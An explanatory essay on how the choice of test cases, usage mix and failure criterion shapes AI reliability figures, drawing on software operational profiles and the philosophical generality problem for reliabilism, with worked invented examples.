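# Which cases should count when measuring an AI system's reliability: test sets and real use

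## What a reliability figure is an average over

The reliability of an AI system is the probability that it does what its users require, without failure, under stated conditions of use. NIST, the US standards agency, took its definition for AI from an international technical standard, which calls an item reliable if it can perform as required for a given time under given conditions. An older American software standard defines reliability as a probability and ties it to a specified environment. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, adapted that standard to the language models behind chatbots. Because a language model does nothing until someone gives it a task, they count tasks instead of the hours that earlier engineers counted. They define reliability as the probability that the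 model completes a stated number of future tasks without failing any.

A reliability figure, such as "this system is 91% reliable", is an average over a set of cases. A case is one occasion on which somebody gives the system an input, along with any context, and on which somebody can judge the output. The set of cases behind a figure, together with how often each sort of case occurs in it, is the figure's reference class. Changing the reference class can change the figure even when the system stays the same.

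Most published reliability figures are averages over a designer test set, which is a set of cases chosen by the people who build or benchmark the system, usually before anyone uses it. (A benchmark is a shared test set on which developers compare systems.) Software engineers have long preferred to use an operational profile, which consists of the kinds of case that a stated group of users brings to the system and how often each occurs. Anyone can download a test set and mark the answers automatically, but somebody has to study the users to find their operational profile, and two groups may have quite different ones. The cases that count can therefore be chosen by the designer, taken from the record of use, or made to depend on what a particular user asks for and can tell apart.

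A reliability figure also needs a failure criterion, the rule that determines which outputs count as failures for a given user. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes this rule from the procedure for applying it, which testers call an oracle. An oracle can be an answer key, an automatic check or a panel of reviewers, and it can be wrong. For example, a reviewer who passes a wrong answer raises the recorded score without changing the system's reliability.

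### One case, many classes

The difficulty of choosing a reference class is much older than AI. In 1876 the English logician John Venn illustrated it with the problem of estimating how likely John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, is to live to sixty-one. An insurer with good records can work out what proportion of fifty-year-old Englishmen live that long, and what proportion of people with tuberculosis do. The two proportions differ, and Smith belongs to both groups and many others. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, later named the problem and advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

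That advice is sensible, but it soon stops helping. As the class narrows, it contains fewer records, until only Smith is left and there is no frequency to consult. The records may also cover Englishmen of fifty and consumptives separately, but not people who are both. Neither class is narrower than the other, so the advice gives no way to choose between them.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that accounts that don't define probability as a frequency, including some that treat it as a degree of belief, have their own versions of the reference class problem. His partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional, a probability of one thing given another. On this view, Smith has one chance of reaching sixty-one given that he is English and fifty, and another given that he is consumptive. This removes the apparent contradiction, but the insurer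 still has to decide which of the two to use when setting his premium.

Reliability figures behave in the same way. Suppose a parent types at midnight that her child has a rash, and forgets to mention the fever. Her case is a medical question, a question from a layperson, and a description that leaves out a key symptom, and the system may have a different success rate for each of those classes. (Philosophers of knowledge struggle with a close relative of this, the generality problem.)

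### One system, three scores

The dependence on the reference class is easy to write down. Sort the cases into kinds, and call a kind *d*. Let *P(d)* be the share of cases that are of kind *d*, so that the shares add up to 1, and let *s(d)* be the system's success rate on that kind. The reliability for a single case drawn from the mix *P* is then

$$R(P) = \sum_d P(d)\, s(d)$$

Zhao writes the same sum with failures in place of successes. The system supplies *s*, and the people who use it supply *P*.

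An invented example shows how much *P* can matter. A symptom assistant names the likely condition from a description of an illness. It succeeds on 95% of textbook cases, 85% of complete descriptions by patients, and 50% of descriptions that omit a key symptom. Its makers test it mostly on textbook cases. A nurse who uses it knows what to ask a patient before typing, but a layperson at home does not.

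| Kind of case | Success rate | Share in test set | Share in nurse's use | Share in layperson's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook case | 95% | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Complete patient description | 85% | 15% | 40% | 30% |
| Description omitting a key symptom | 50% | 5% | 10% | 60% |
| Score for the whole mix | | 91.25% | 86.5% | 65% |

The score for the test set is 0.80 × 95 + 0.15 × 85 + 0.05 × 50 = 91.25. The other two columns are calculated with the same three success rates, because the assistant is the same. The gap between the scores widens over several tasks. If the cases arrive independently, the chance of ten successes in a row is the score raised to the tenth power, which is about 40% for the test mix and a little over 1% for the layperson.

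There is a limit to how far two such scores can differ. Subtracting one sum from the other gives

$$R(P) - R(Q) = \sum_d \big(P(d) - Q(d)\big)\, s(d)$$

Between the test set and the layperson's use, the share of textbook cases falls by 70 points, while the share of complete descriptions rises by 15 and that of incomplete ones by 55. The total variation distance between the two mixes is half the sum of the absolute differences in share, which is 0.7 here. This means that 70 of every 100 cases have to change kind to turn one mix into the other. At worst, each of those cases goes from certain success to certain failure, so the scores cannot differ by more than 70 percentage points.

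The actual gap is 26.25 points. Moving 15 cases in 100 from a success rate of 95% to one of 85% lowers the score by 1.5 points, and moving 55 from 95% to 50% lowers it by 24.75. A tighter limit on the gap multiplies the distance between the mixes by the spread between the best and worst success rates, which gives 0.7 × 45 = 31.5 points. The gap can therefore be large only if the mixes differ and the system does better on some kinds of case than on others, since an assistant that did equally well on every kind would get the same score on any mix.

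This assumes that *s(d)* is the same for every group of users, which is true only if the kinds are defined narrowly enough. If nurses leave out minor symptoms and laypeople leave out the decisive one, then "omits a key symptom" combines cases of different difficulty, and the limit no longer applies.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four commercial language models on two sets of reading questions and found that some performed evenly across the sets and others did not. The first set has yes/no questions about short passages, and the second has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% on the first and 84.0% on the second, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% and 55.2%. The researchers then varied the assumed share of high-school questions from 10% to 90%. By the formula above, that change lowers Sonnet's overall score from 89.4% to 84.6%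 and GPT-4o's from 87.3% to 58.8%.

Even the ranking of systems can depend on the mix of questions. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same company, scored 89.0% and 82.0%, so GPT-4o is the better choice only for someone whose school-type questions make up less than about 7% of the total. GPT-4o's 55.2% on those questions is oddly low compared with GPT-4o-mini's score and may reflect a fault in the prompting or scoring, but the arithmetic would be the same for any system with such uneven scores. The mixes were illustrative, and nobody had measured how often real users ask either type of question.

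In the same experiment, the researchers had no records of use, so they weighted each set of questions by its size. Coding tasks made up 14.9% of the total and reading questions 85.1%, only because the reading sets are larger. All four models failed more than half of the coding tasks, so they would be much less reliable for a programmer than the combined figure suggests. The researchers acknowledge that the weights are a stand-in. A developer who reports the plain average over a benchmark also gives more weight to whichever kind of task has more questions, often without saying so.

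### What a held-out test set guarantees

The standard precaution against a machine learning system that merely fits the examples it learned from is to train it on one part of the data and hold back the rest for a final test. As Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, the success rate on the test cases is an unbiased estimate of the success rate on future cases from the same source, provided that the test cases were drawn at random from that source and the developers settled on the system before looking at them. A serious error in the estimate becomes less likely as the test set grows.

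Hoeffding's inequality, a textbook result about averages, puts a number on this. With *N* independent test cases, the probability that the estimate is off by ε or more is at most

$$2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

For 1,000 cases and an error of 5 percentage points, that comes to less than 1.4%.

The guarantee applies before the sample is drawn, so an unlucky sample can still mislead. Grote and colleagues stress that it also works only once. A developer who sees the result, adjusts the system and tests again on the same cases has begun to fit the system to the test, and later scores will overstate its reliability.

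The guarantee also covers only cases from the same source as the test cases. If the makers of the symptom assistant drew 1,000 cases from their 80/15/5 source, they could trust the score to within a few points for further cases from that source. Testing a million cases would make the 91.25% estimate more precise but wouldn't move it closer to the layperson's 65%.

A 2026 NIST report, as summarised by the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, draws a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across a broader population of similar questions. Evaluators commonly average the scores on the questions, and NIST points out that they may not make clear which of the two they want to measure. The choice affects the margin of error. NIST demonstrated methods for estimating generalized accuracy on 22 language models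 and three popular benchmarks. But "similar" here means similar to the questions in the benchmark, so the symptom assistant's generalized accuracy would still be its accuracy on mostly textbook cases.

Applying a test result to real use requires assuming that the two settings are alike. In *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, Spelda and Stritecky describe two inferences, the second building on the first. The machine generalises from its training data to new cases, and the test set measures how well it does so. A person then generalises from the test to the place of use, and no test score measures how reliable that second inference is. They argue that where conditions are unstable, any argument that the human inference is reliable is circular, because the statistical theory it relies on already assumes a stable source of data. They conclude that the most we can do is favour whichever method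 has the best record so far.

Inferring how a system will perform on untested cases raises the general problem of induction, which bridge builders also face. A narrower and more useful question is whether the test cases resemble those in real use. A good test score is no evidence on this, but it is a question of fact that people can often check directly.

Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of cases used to train or test a system and the mix it later receives. It may exist from the first day of use, as with the symptom assistant, or develop later. Grote and colleagues give the example of Covid-19, where many early symptoms lost their value as predictors as the virus mutated. Patients might still describe the same symptoms while the right answer changes, so *s(d)* drops though *P(d)* stays the same. A system can also cause the shift itself. For example, governments use epidemic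 forecasts to decide when to lift lockdowns, and those decisions change the epidemic.

### Where the gap between test and use comes from

The formula describes the gap that arises when the test set and real use contain different mixes of cases. This gap is the easiest to correct in theory, because anyone who knows the success rate for each kind of case and the mix in real use can reweight the test results.

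Even with the same mix of cases, the reliability users experience can differ from the reported figure if they count different answers as failures. Suppose the makers of the symptom assistant count an answer as a success if it includes the right condition. That may satisfy the nurse, but the layperson wants to know whether to go to hospital tonight. If one in ten of the answers that pass the makers' test gives her no usable advice on that (another invented number), the assistant's reliability for her falls from 65% to 58.5%.

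Refusals raise the same issue. Zhao cites Zhou and colleagues (2024), who sorted the outputs of several families of language models into correct, avoidant and incorrect. Models that developers had adapted to follow instructions were correct more often, but they also avoided fewer questions and produced more wrong answers that sounded plausible. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad an evasive answer is for the person asking. For the layperson with a sick child, "please consult a doctor" might be a failure or exactly what she needed, and we can't tell which from the percentage of correct answers alone.

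The result also depends on the person who decides what to do after the assistant names a condition. Grote and colleagues point out that this person is often an expert, with her own preliminary judgement and other evidence to weigh against the assistant's output. A person can make the outcome better or worse than the output. If the nurse catches half of the assistant's failures and never spoils a correct answer, her figure rises from 86.5% to 93.25%, which is higher than the test score. If the layperson catches none of the failures, and misreads or ignores one in five of the answers that would have helped her, her figure falls from 58.5% to 46.8%.

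No test of the assistant alone could predict either figure. Genin and Grote argued in 2021 that the ideal way to learn whether a system helps clinicians decide more reliably is to run randomised trials that include the clinicians, though such trials are harder to design for this kind of software than for drugs.

In the invented case, the layperson ends up 44.45 points below the published score. The mix of cases accounts for 26.25 of those points, the failure criterion for 6.5, and her handling of the answers for 11.7, if we subtract them in that order. Better-chosen test cases would have revealed the 26.25-point loss. The makers would have to ask users what they need from an answer to find the 6.5-point loss, and watch them use the answers to find the 11.7-point loss.

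## Philosophical arguments about which cases should count

The layperson has to decide whether to believe what the symptom assistant tells her. Its reliability should affect her decision, but she could use any of several reliability figures, one for each set of cases. Philosophers who explain justified belief in terms of reliability have faced the same choice since the 1970s. They ask whether one person is justified in one belief on one occasion, so they can't just use the average that is easiest to calculate.

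### Justification as a success rate

Process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes the examples he started from. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often produce false beliefs, and we think of beliefs formed in these ways as unjustified. Perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true beliefs, which we think of as justified. Goldman explained this difference by arguing that justification depends on how often the process produces true beliefs.

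Whether a belief is justified depends on the process that actually produced it. Suppose Arthur has good reason to believe two things that together imply a third, but he believes the third only because he wants it to be true. That belief is unjustified, even though he could have inferred it from the other two.

Goldman did not say exactly how high the success rate must be, only that it has to be well above half and needn't be 100%. He also allowed that the rate could be read either as a frequency among the beliefs people actually form or as a propensity that includes what would happen in merely possible situations.

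A person who believes whatever an AI system outputs is using a belief-forming process that succeeds as often as the system does. A reliabilist needs a reference class to assess that person's belief.

### The generality problem

*The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) gives the standard statement of the difficulty. Smith looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple near the house. The chain of events from the light on the leaves to her belief happens only once, so it has no success rate. Only a process type has one, and this chain belongs to endlessly many types. For example, Smith formed a belief by sight, judged a species by the shape of a leaf, and identified a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window pane. People who identify trees behind solid obstructions are usually wrong, yet Smith's belief is very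 well justified.

The reliabilist therefore needs a rule for choosing the type, and Conee and Feldman set three conditions on it. The rule must be principled, which excludes picking a type for each case to suit the verdict we already favour. They compared that to claiming that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, then deciding which horses are suitable after seeing the results. The rule must also pick types whose reliability matches how well justified the beliefs are. Finally, it must describe the types without presupposing the answer. A rule that recognised only two types, belief based on adequate evidence and belief based on inadequate evidence, would fail this condition. They thought the prospects of finding a rule that meets all three were "worse than bleak".

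A type of belief-forming process can be too broad or too narrow. *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem* (Olsson, 2016) gives the example of Jones, who reads in the local newspaper that he has won the lottery. "Forming a belief by reading" is too broad, because it covers everything people read, not just the newspaper. "Jones's coming to believe that he won, on 1 May 2007" is too narrow. It has one member, so it is 100% reliable if he won and 0% reliable if he didn't. Reichenbach's rule would exclude that type, because a single case provides no reliable statistics, but many other types would remain.

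Conee and Feldman also noted that, even once the type is settled, someone has to say which occasions of its use count towards the success rate. They borrowed William Alston's answer, which was to count a wide range of situations of the sort people typically encounter, and did not discuss the question further.

Deciding which cases should count is hard even if we consider only when they occurred. Suppose a shop's forecasting system makes 1,000 predictions of demand a month and gets 90% of them right for two years. Then buying habits change, and the next month it gets 50% right. Its overall accuracy is still 88.4%, so a manager who relies on it seems justified if all its predictions count, but not if only the latest month's do.

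In *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, Frise (2017) calls these two ways of counting Historical Reliability and Proximate Reliability. He describes three others and argues that every plausible choice has implausible consequences. He treats the choice of period and the choice of type as different problems, because solving either one leaves the other open. He notes that both appear to be versions of the reference class problem.

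### An argument from image classifiers

In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Stefan Buijsman uses AI systems to take up the task that Conee and Feldman had set aside. He imagines a computer user who cannot see a picture. An image classifier, which labels what pictures contain, outputs "dog", and she believes that the picture contains a dog. She knows nothing about the system, except that she may have heard it did well in tests.

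1. A user like this can have a justified belief.
2. The classifier is unreliable over all possible inputs.
3. The process type is simply "believing what this system outputs".
4. Therefore the reliability that justifies her belief must be reliability over some smaller set of inputs.

In support of the first premise, he points out that self-driving cars rely on such classifiers and do fairly well on highways. Simple models also predict house prices better than people do, provided that the houses resemble those in the training data. (On other houses they do worse than people, and users who didn't know how the models worked relied on them more there.)

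A strict reliabilist could deny that anyone gets a justified belief from a classifier. But this argument would be hard to limit to machines, since human and animal perception also fails over a wide enough range of possible scenes.

Buijsman gives three reasons for the second premise. The first is that a classifier accepts any grid of pixel values, including nonsense. Even a picture of ten by ten pixels, each black or white, can take 2<sup>100</sup> forms, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, and nearly all of them look like static. Developers seldom include "I don't know" among the possible labels, and including it would not catch every nonsensical picture, because it is hard to measure how confident a classifier should be. People can also change a sensible picture's label completely by altering the picture slightly, sometimes by a single pixel. Classifiers have labelled an altered picture of a yellow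 bus "ostrich" and an altered picture of three dogs "train", the second with a score of 0.95.

Classifiers also mislabel realistic pictures. In 2019, Alcorn and colleagues tested a classifier on vehicles in different poses. It correctly labelled a school bus and a motor scooter with full confidence in their usual positions. But it mistook the scooter doing a wheelie for a parachute, an overturned school bus for a snowplough, and an overturned fire engine for a bobsled. It misclassified 97% of all possible poses. That figure describes a 2019 system and may not hold for current ones. Better classifiers could weaken this part of the argument, though they would still have to give static some label.

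The third reason is drift, a distribution shift that develops after training. During the Covid-19 pandemic, systems that predicted demand for products failed because people suddenly bought far more hand gel and face masks. A sudden purchase of garden equipment, which fraud detectors had treated as suspicious, stopped being a good sign of fraud.

The three reasons are not equally strong. If reliability is how often the beliefs people actually form are true, static hardly matters, because almost nobody submits it to a classifier and believes the result. Alston's standard also excludes static. Against these versions of reliabilism, the argument has to rely on poses and drift, or on a separate objection to counting typical use.

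### Would a narrower process do?

An opponent can instead attack the third premise by keeping every case in the calculation and narrowing the process to, say, "believing this classifier about upright vehicles". The narrow process has the same success rate over all its cases as the broad process has over upright vehicles. Buijsman accepts that this move is possible in theory but argues that the leading rules for choosing a process type don't permit it.

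Juan Comesaña's rule sorts processes by the evidence on which the person bases her belief. The user's evidence is that the system output "dog", whether the picture shows a dog in a normal pose or a doctored bus, so both cases belong to the same type. If she had been warned that the picture was unusual, she would have further evidence and the type would change.

Olsson and Martin Jönsson look instead at how ordinary people describe the way someone came to a belief. Psychologists in the 1970s found that people name objects at a middle level of generality, saying "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador". In one of their studies, at least 530 of 540 answers agreed on the same word. Jönsson showed people film clips of characters reaching conclusions, and the viewers largely agreed on which verb described what each character had done. Their estimates of reliability also rose and fell with their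 judgements of justification.

Buijsman expects people to say that the user believes there is a dog "because the AI says so", without mentioning poses or lighting. The prediction is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. Olsson has described a suitable experiment. One group watches about twenty clips and judges whether the character's belief in each is justified, while another group watches the same clips and judges whether the character formed the belief reliably.

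Jack Lyons proposes another rule, on which two processes are of the same type if they follow the same steps and share the same parameters. A parameter is a psychological variable that changes how the processing goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such types will usually be very narrow. Smith's type, for example, would include the lighting and where her attention was. Buijsman nevertheless gets a broad type from the rule, because the user reads the word "dog" the same way every time, and the things that make a classifier fail don't affect how she processes it.

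Which cases should count depends on where the belief-forming process begins. Sanford Goldberg has argued that whether a hearer's belief is justified depends partly on the reliability of the processes in the speaker's head. If the same holds when the speaker is a machine, then the classifier's processing is part of the belief-forming process, and the pose of the vehicle could be one of the parameters. Buijsman points out that the classifier runs the same algorithm on every input. This shows that the steps are the same, but Lyons also requires the parameters to be the same.

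James Beebe's rule is the exception, since it clearly does produce narrow types. It starts with all processes that solve the same kind of problem, by the same procedure, in the same kind of mind. It then divides them by every factor *F* that makes a difference to success, that is, whenever

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{type and } F) \neq P(\text{true} \mid \text{type})$$

The relevant type is the broadest one that contains the case at hand and that no such factor can divide further. For a classifier, doctored pictures would form one type and unusual poses another, as the opponent wanted.

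Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson objected in 2013 that the dividing goes on until each type contains only true beliefs or only false ones. An example from Lyons shows how. Suppose a child multiplies numbers by adding them. Her answer is right only if

$$m + n = mn, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad (m-1)(n-1) = 1$$

Among positive whole numbers, that happens only when both are 2. She succeeds once in a million for pairs of numbers up to 1,000, once in a hundred for numbers up to 10, and once in four for numbers up to 2. Every restriction changes the rate, so Beebe's rule makes them all relevant. The dividing ends with 2 × 2, the only problem that adding gets right, in one type and all other problems in another.

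The child would then be justified in believing that 2 × 2 = 4 merely because it is true. Likewise, a user would be justified in believing a classifier whenever its output happened to be correct. A theory of justification is useless if it can't distinguish a well-founded belief from a lucky one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dutant and Olsson object that the rule either collapses in this way or sometimes fails to pick out a single type. Samuel Kampa published a revised version of Beebe's approach in 2018 to answer this objection. Buijsman doubts that anyone can find a principled way to keep some non-psychological factors and drop the rest. But he needs something similar himself, because he has to say which differences between inputs matter.

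### Ranges that fail

If the process type stays broad and all possible inputs are too many, we have to choose which inputs count. The designer's natural choice is the held-out test set, which Buijsman calls the validation set. Accuracy on it is often above 90%. But it is small, and developers usually take it from the same collection as the training data, so any kind of case they forgot to collect will be missing from both.

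The philosopher Peter Graham has a more promising idea, which is that a process's reliability matters in normal circumstances. Those are the circumstances in which the process acquired its function of producing true beliefs, whether by natural selection or by learning. Developers adjust a classifier to reduce its errors on training data, so its normal circumstances would be cases similar enough to that data.

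Buijsman objects that training data can leave out normal things. Researchers found that a few pieces of black and white tape on a stop sign could make a classifier label it as a sign for a higher speed limit. He argues that we would blame the data for that failure rather than call the road abnormal.

Counting the cases the designers intended gives the right answer for the stop sign, since they certainly meant the system to read it. But if designers are too ambitious, a system that works well in one area counts as unreliable because they hoped it would do more. They can also expect too little. The makers of GPT-3, a language model released by OpenAI in 2020, were probably trying to build a larger version of its predecessor, and the number of tasks it could do surprised them. It would be odd to call users unjustified in relying on it for those tasks because nobody had planned them.

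That leaves typical use, which is close to Alston's standard and to what engineers call an operational profile. Buijsman objects that an average over everyone's use can hide a group of cases on which the system does very well. His example is software that classified faces by gender and was far more accurate for white men than for other people. Its average reliability across the whole population might be too low to justify believing any of its classifications, even those of white men, which are almost always right.

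The layperson's 65% has the same defect. The 85% for complete descriptions seems more relevant when she describes every symptom, and 65% is too high when she forgets to mention the fever. She may not know whether she has left something out, and a philosopher who thinks this matters would keep the range wide.

### Similar outputs and similar inputs

Buijsman proposes counting only cases whose content is similar to that of the belief in question and whose inputs are similar to the actual input. He adds that success across these cases must not be accidental.

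The restriction on content is needed because a system can be good at one label and poor at another. One study found that image classifiers did well on teapots, cats and hammers and badly on screens and printers. When a system outputs "hammer", we want to know how reliable it is on hammers. He therefore counts the cases in which the system outputs "hammer" and those in which "hammer" would have been correct, so that missed hammers lower the score.

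The proposal can be put in symbols. Let *f(x)* be the system's output for input *x*, and *t(x)* the correct output. Let *x*<sub>0</sub> be the actual input, *c* the output it produced, *d* a measure of the distance between inputs, and *r* the greatest distance allowed. If we take "similar content" to mean the same label, the range is

$$S = \{\, x : d(x, x_0) \le r \ \text{ and } \ (f(x) = c \ \text{ or } \ t(x) = c) \,\}$$

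and the reliability is the share of cases in *S* for which *f(x)* = *t(x)*.

Suppose there are 1,000 similar pictures of tools and 100 of them show a hammer. The system outputs "hammer" for 90 of those 100 and for 20 of the other 900. It has made 30 mistakes, so its accuracy over all the pictures is 97%. But *S* contains only 120 pictures (90 correct, 10 missed and 20 wrongly labelled), so the reliability over *S* is 75%.

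It is debatable whether the missed hammers should count. When a user reads the label "hammer", the chance that it is right is 90 out of 110, or about 82%. The ten misses never led anyone to believe that a hammer was present. Buijsman includes them because he is assessing how well the process detects hammers in general, which isn't quite what the user wants to know.

The method easily handles the child who adds. Among the pairs in which each number is at most one away from 2, three have 4 as either the child's answer or the correct answer (1 and 3, 2 and 2, 3 and 1), and she gets only one of them right. This poor result appears only if the range contains more than the actual case, so Buijsman requires a minimum size for the range. He also forbids choosing the range by looking at where the process succeeds.

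Buijsman compares his proposal to Timothy Williamson's safety condition on knowledge, under which a person doesn't know something if there is even one close case in which they believe it falsely. That condition would be very demanding for image classifiers, because a small change to an image can alter its label. Buijsman is concerned with justification, so he requires only a high success rate among close cases, probably over a wider range.

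A developer who followed his view would have to publish a separate reliability figure for each label in each neighbourhood of inputs, rather than a single overall figure. She would also have to tell the user which figure applied to the case on the screen.

### Athena and Fortuna

*Transglobal Reliabilism* (Henderson and Horgan, 2006) gives the best-known objection to measuring reliability locally. It adapts an old example about a district full of fake barns, façades that look like barns from the road. In this version, all the yellow buildings happen to be real barns, but many buildings of other colours are façades.

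Henderson and Horgan discuss two people who identify barns in the same district. Athena has long experience of barns and recognises them by their general appearance, but in this district she is often wrong. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday and now believes that any yellow building is a barn, because that one was yellow. Her rule is always right in this district. Most people are supposed to think that Athena is justified and Fortuna isn't, despite Fortuna's better local record. Henderson and Horgan conclude that a justifying process must be reliable across a wide range of possible environments.

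Graham replied that this is too strict a requirement for perception. Some birds recognise a mate by the colour of its beak, which works where they live but would fail in many other possible environments. In his view, Fortuna falls short because she is reliable by luck, whereas it is no accident that Athena's process is reliable in normal conditions. A theory can therefore require success to be non-accidental without requiring it in every possible environment.

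Buijsman accepts Graham's reply and thinks that his own range of cases already counts against Fortuna's reliability. By "local" he means similar inputs, wherever they occur. Red barns are much like yellow ones, so they belong in the range, and Fortuna misses them all.

Whether Athena is justified depends on the size of the district. If it is small, most of the similar inputs lie outside it and she remains justified. If it is large and varied enough to cover the whole range of similar inputs, she isn't justified, though she is hardly to blame for trusting her eyes.

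Many people will think that last verdict is wrong, but it is unclear how much weight such reactions deserve. A talk by David Rose in Washington University in St. Louis' *WIPS* series cites experiments in which participants overwhelmingly said a person who correctly identifies a real barn among façades knows it is a barn. Some philosophers take those results as evidence against reliabilism as a whole.

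### Who decides what is similar

Buijsman treats the colour of a barn and the colour of a beak differently. When he assesses young birds that recognise a parent by a red spot on its beak, he excludes parents with spots of other colours because the birds' process relies on red. But Fortuna's process relies on yellow in the same way. His other reason is that a green spot is implausible, whereas a red barn isn't. But a green spot is implausible because birds like these don't have one in the world they live in. Judging plausibility therefore requires knowing what is normal, a notion he had wanted to do without.

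The measure of distance raises a more practical problem. As an example, Buijsman cites a formula that Wachter and colleagues published in 2017 in work on explaining automated decisions:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The distance between two inputs is the sum of their differences in each feature, with each difference divided by how much that feature usually varies (its median absolute deviation). Suppose loan applicants' ages typically lie 10 years from the median age, and their incomes £8,000 from the median income. Two applicants who differ by 5 years in age and £4,000 in income are then at a distance of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

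That is reasonable for loan forms, but the features of a photograph are its pixels. Shifting a photograph of a dog slightly to the left changes a great many pixels, so the formula may place the new picture far from the old one. Altering a single pixel keeps the two very close. The range could then fill up with altered copies of one photograph and leave out most other photographs of dogs. To avoid this, somebody has to decide that breed, pose and lighting matter and that position in the frame doesn't. The developer, the user and a regulator might all decide differently, and Buijsman doesn't say whose decision should stand.

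A good measure of distance determines only which cases are in the range. A success rate also depends on how often each case occurs, which is *P(d)* in the earlier formula. The classifier's success rate may be very low if every possible doctored copy counts equally, but very high if each copy is weighted by how often people encounter it. Buijsman writes at one point that the changes to the input should be plausible or probable. If "probable" means likely to turn up in use, then the weights come from the record of use, which he rejected as a way of fixing the range.

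Another gap in Buijsman's account is drift, in which the right answers for similar inputs change over time. To a fraud detector, a purchase of garden equipment in 2020 has much the same features as one in 2019, but the right answer has changed. Unless the date is among the features, no measure of distance between inputs can separate the year the detector worked from the year it failed. Buijsman uses drift to argue against counting all inputs, but he does not include the choice of period in his own account.

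He also leaves the full explanation of "non-accidental" to future work. He suggests that success is non-accidental when training produced it, as with the face software's success on white men. But Fortuna also learned from an example, and she succeeds on buildings that resemble it. Henderson and Horgan can answer that she has never had the chance to correct her mistakes, but then we need to know how much correction is enough. And if GPT-3's unplanned abilities can justify a user's beliefs, as he says, then non-accidental success can't require that anybody trained the system for the task.

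By March 2026, Buijsman's university listed only one citation of the paper, and no published reply seems to have appeared. *Reliabilism and Defeat* (2025) works with similar ideas. It starts from the view that a belief is justified if similar beliefs are or would be true, and recommends a flexible notion of similarity. This helps explain how new evidence can undermine a reliably formed belief. A drawback is that some people count as justified under the flexible notion even though they have learned excellent evidence for a belief and ignored it.

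People who reject reliabilism still have to choose which cases count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Bishop has argued that a version of the generality problem arises for any theory that lets people justify a belief by pointing out that they reached it in a reliable way. A layperson who trusts the symptom assistant because it scored 91.25% is reasoning like that. Her argument is only as good as her reason for using that figure rather than 65% or 50%, which are also true of the assistant.

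## How software engineers estimate reliability from expected use

A company about to release the symptom assistant wants to know how often the product will fail its customers. An average over those customers' use gives this rate, although, as Buijsman objected, an average can hide a group for whom the system works unusually well or badly. Software engineers have calculated such averages for decades, and they can partly meet his objection by calculating a separate average for each group whose use they can describe.

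### The operational profile

In 1973, John Musa was a software manager at Bell Labs, under pressure to deliver more reliable programs sooner and at lower cost. He responded by concentrating effort on the functions that customers would use most. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) explains how to develop an operational profile and use it to allocate development and testing effort.

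In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, he illustrated the method with Fone Follower, a disguised version of a real AT&T product that forwarded calls to whatever numbers its subscribers had entered. The profile lists the product's operations, such as entering a number or processing a fax call, with the probability of each. Fax calls had a probability of 17%, so they received 85 of the 500 test cases. (In slides about the same example, Musa (1999) put fax calls at 15%, which would mean 75 cases.)

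Within each operation, the testers sorted inputs into equivalence classes, which are groups that the program processes differently. For fax calls, one class was forwarding numbers in the local calling area. The testers chose among the classes with equal probability, so the profile determined how many fax calls they tested, but not how many of those went to local numbers. If nearly all real faxes are local, and local calls fail more or less often than others, the test gives the wrong failure rate for faxes.

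Engineers new to the method often worry that they don't know how often each operation will occur, but Musa replied that their company usually does. It has records of how the previous release was used, and somebody probably had to estimate demand for each function to get the product approved. Without that information, engineers can make a reasonable guess, and he thought that even a profile with errors was far better than none.

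Musa also reported that after AT&T applied his methods to a telephone switching system, customers reported a tenth as many problems and development took 30% less time. But he taught courses in the method and didn't compare the project with a similar one that didn't use it. His reply about frequencies is more convincing for a telephone exchange, which has a fixed list of functions, than for a chatbot that people can ask about anything.

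### Why a count of faults is not a failure rate

Most testers choose inputs that they expect to cause failures, such as extreme values, so that programmers can fix the faults behind them. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, call this debug testing. In operational testing, testers instead draw inputs at random from the operational profile and wait for failures. Only a small minority of industrial organisations used operational testing at the time, and experienced developers of flight-control software were alarmed by the suggestion that they should give up debug testing.

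Debug testing can find many faults that hardly ever affect anyone. Zhao recounts a 1984 study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. People notice such faults only because many machines run the same program. With 1,000 machines running, a given fault would cause a failure on one of them about every five years.

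Removing 100 faults that each appear once every 5,000 years on one machine reduces that machine's failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that appears every five years reduces it by 0.2, ten times as much. Fixing 100 faults may therefore help users less than fixing one, and a program with many known faults may be more reliable than one with few.

It is also hard to say what counts as one fault. Programmers usually identify a fault by the change that fixes it, but two teams could fix the same failures with different changes and so count different numbers of faults. Frankl and colleagues avoided this problem by working with failure regions, which are sets of inputs that stop causing failures after a particular change.

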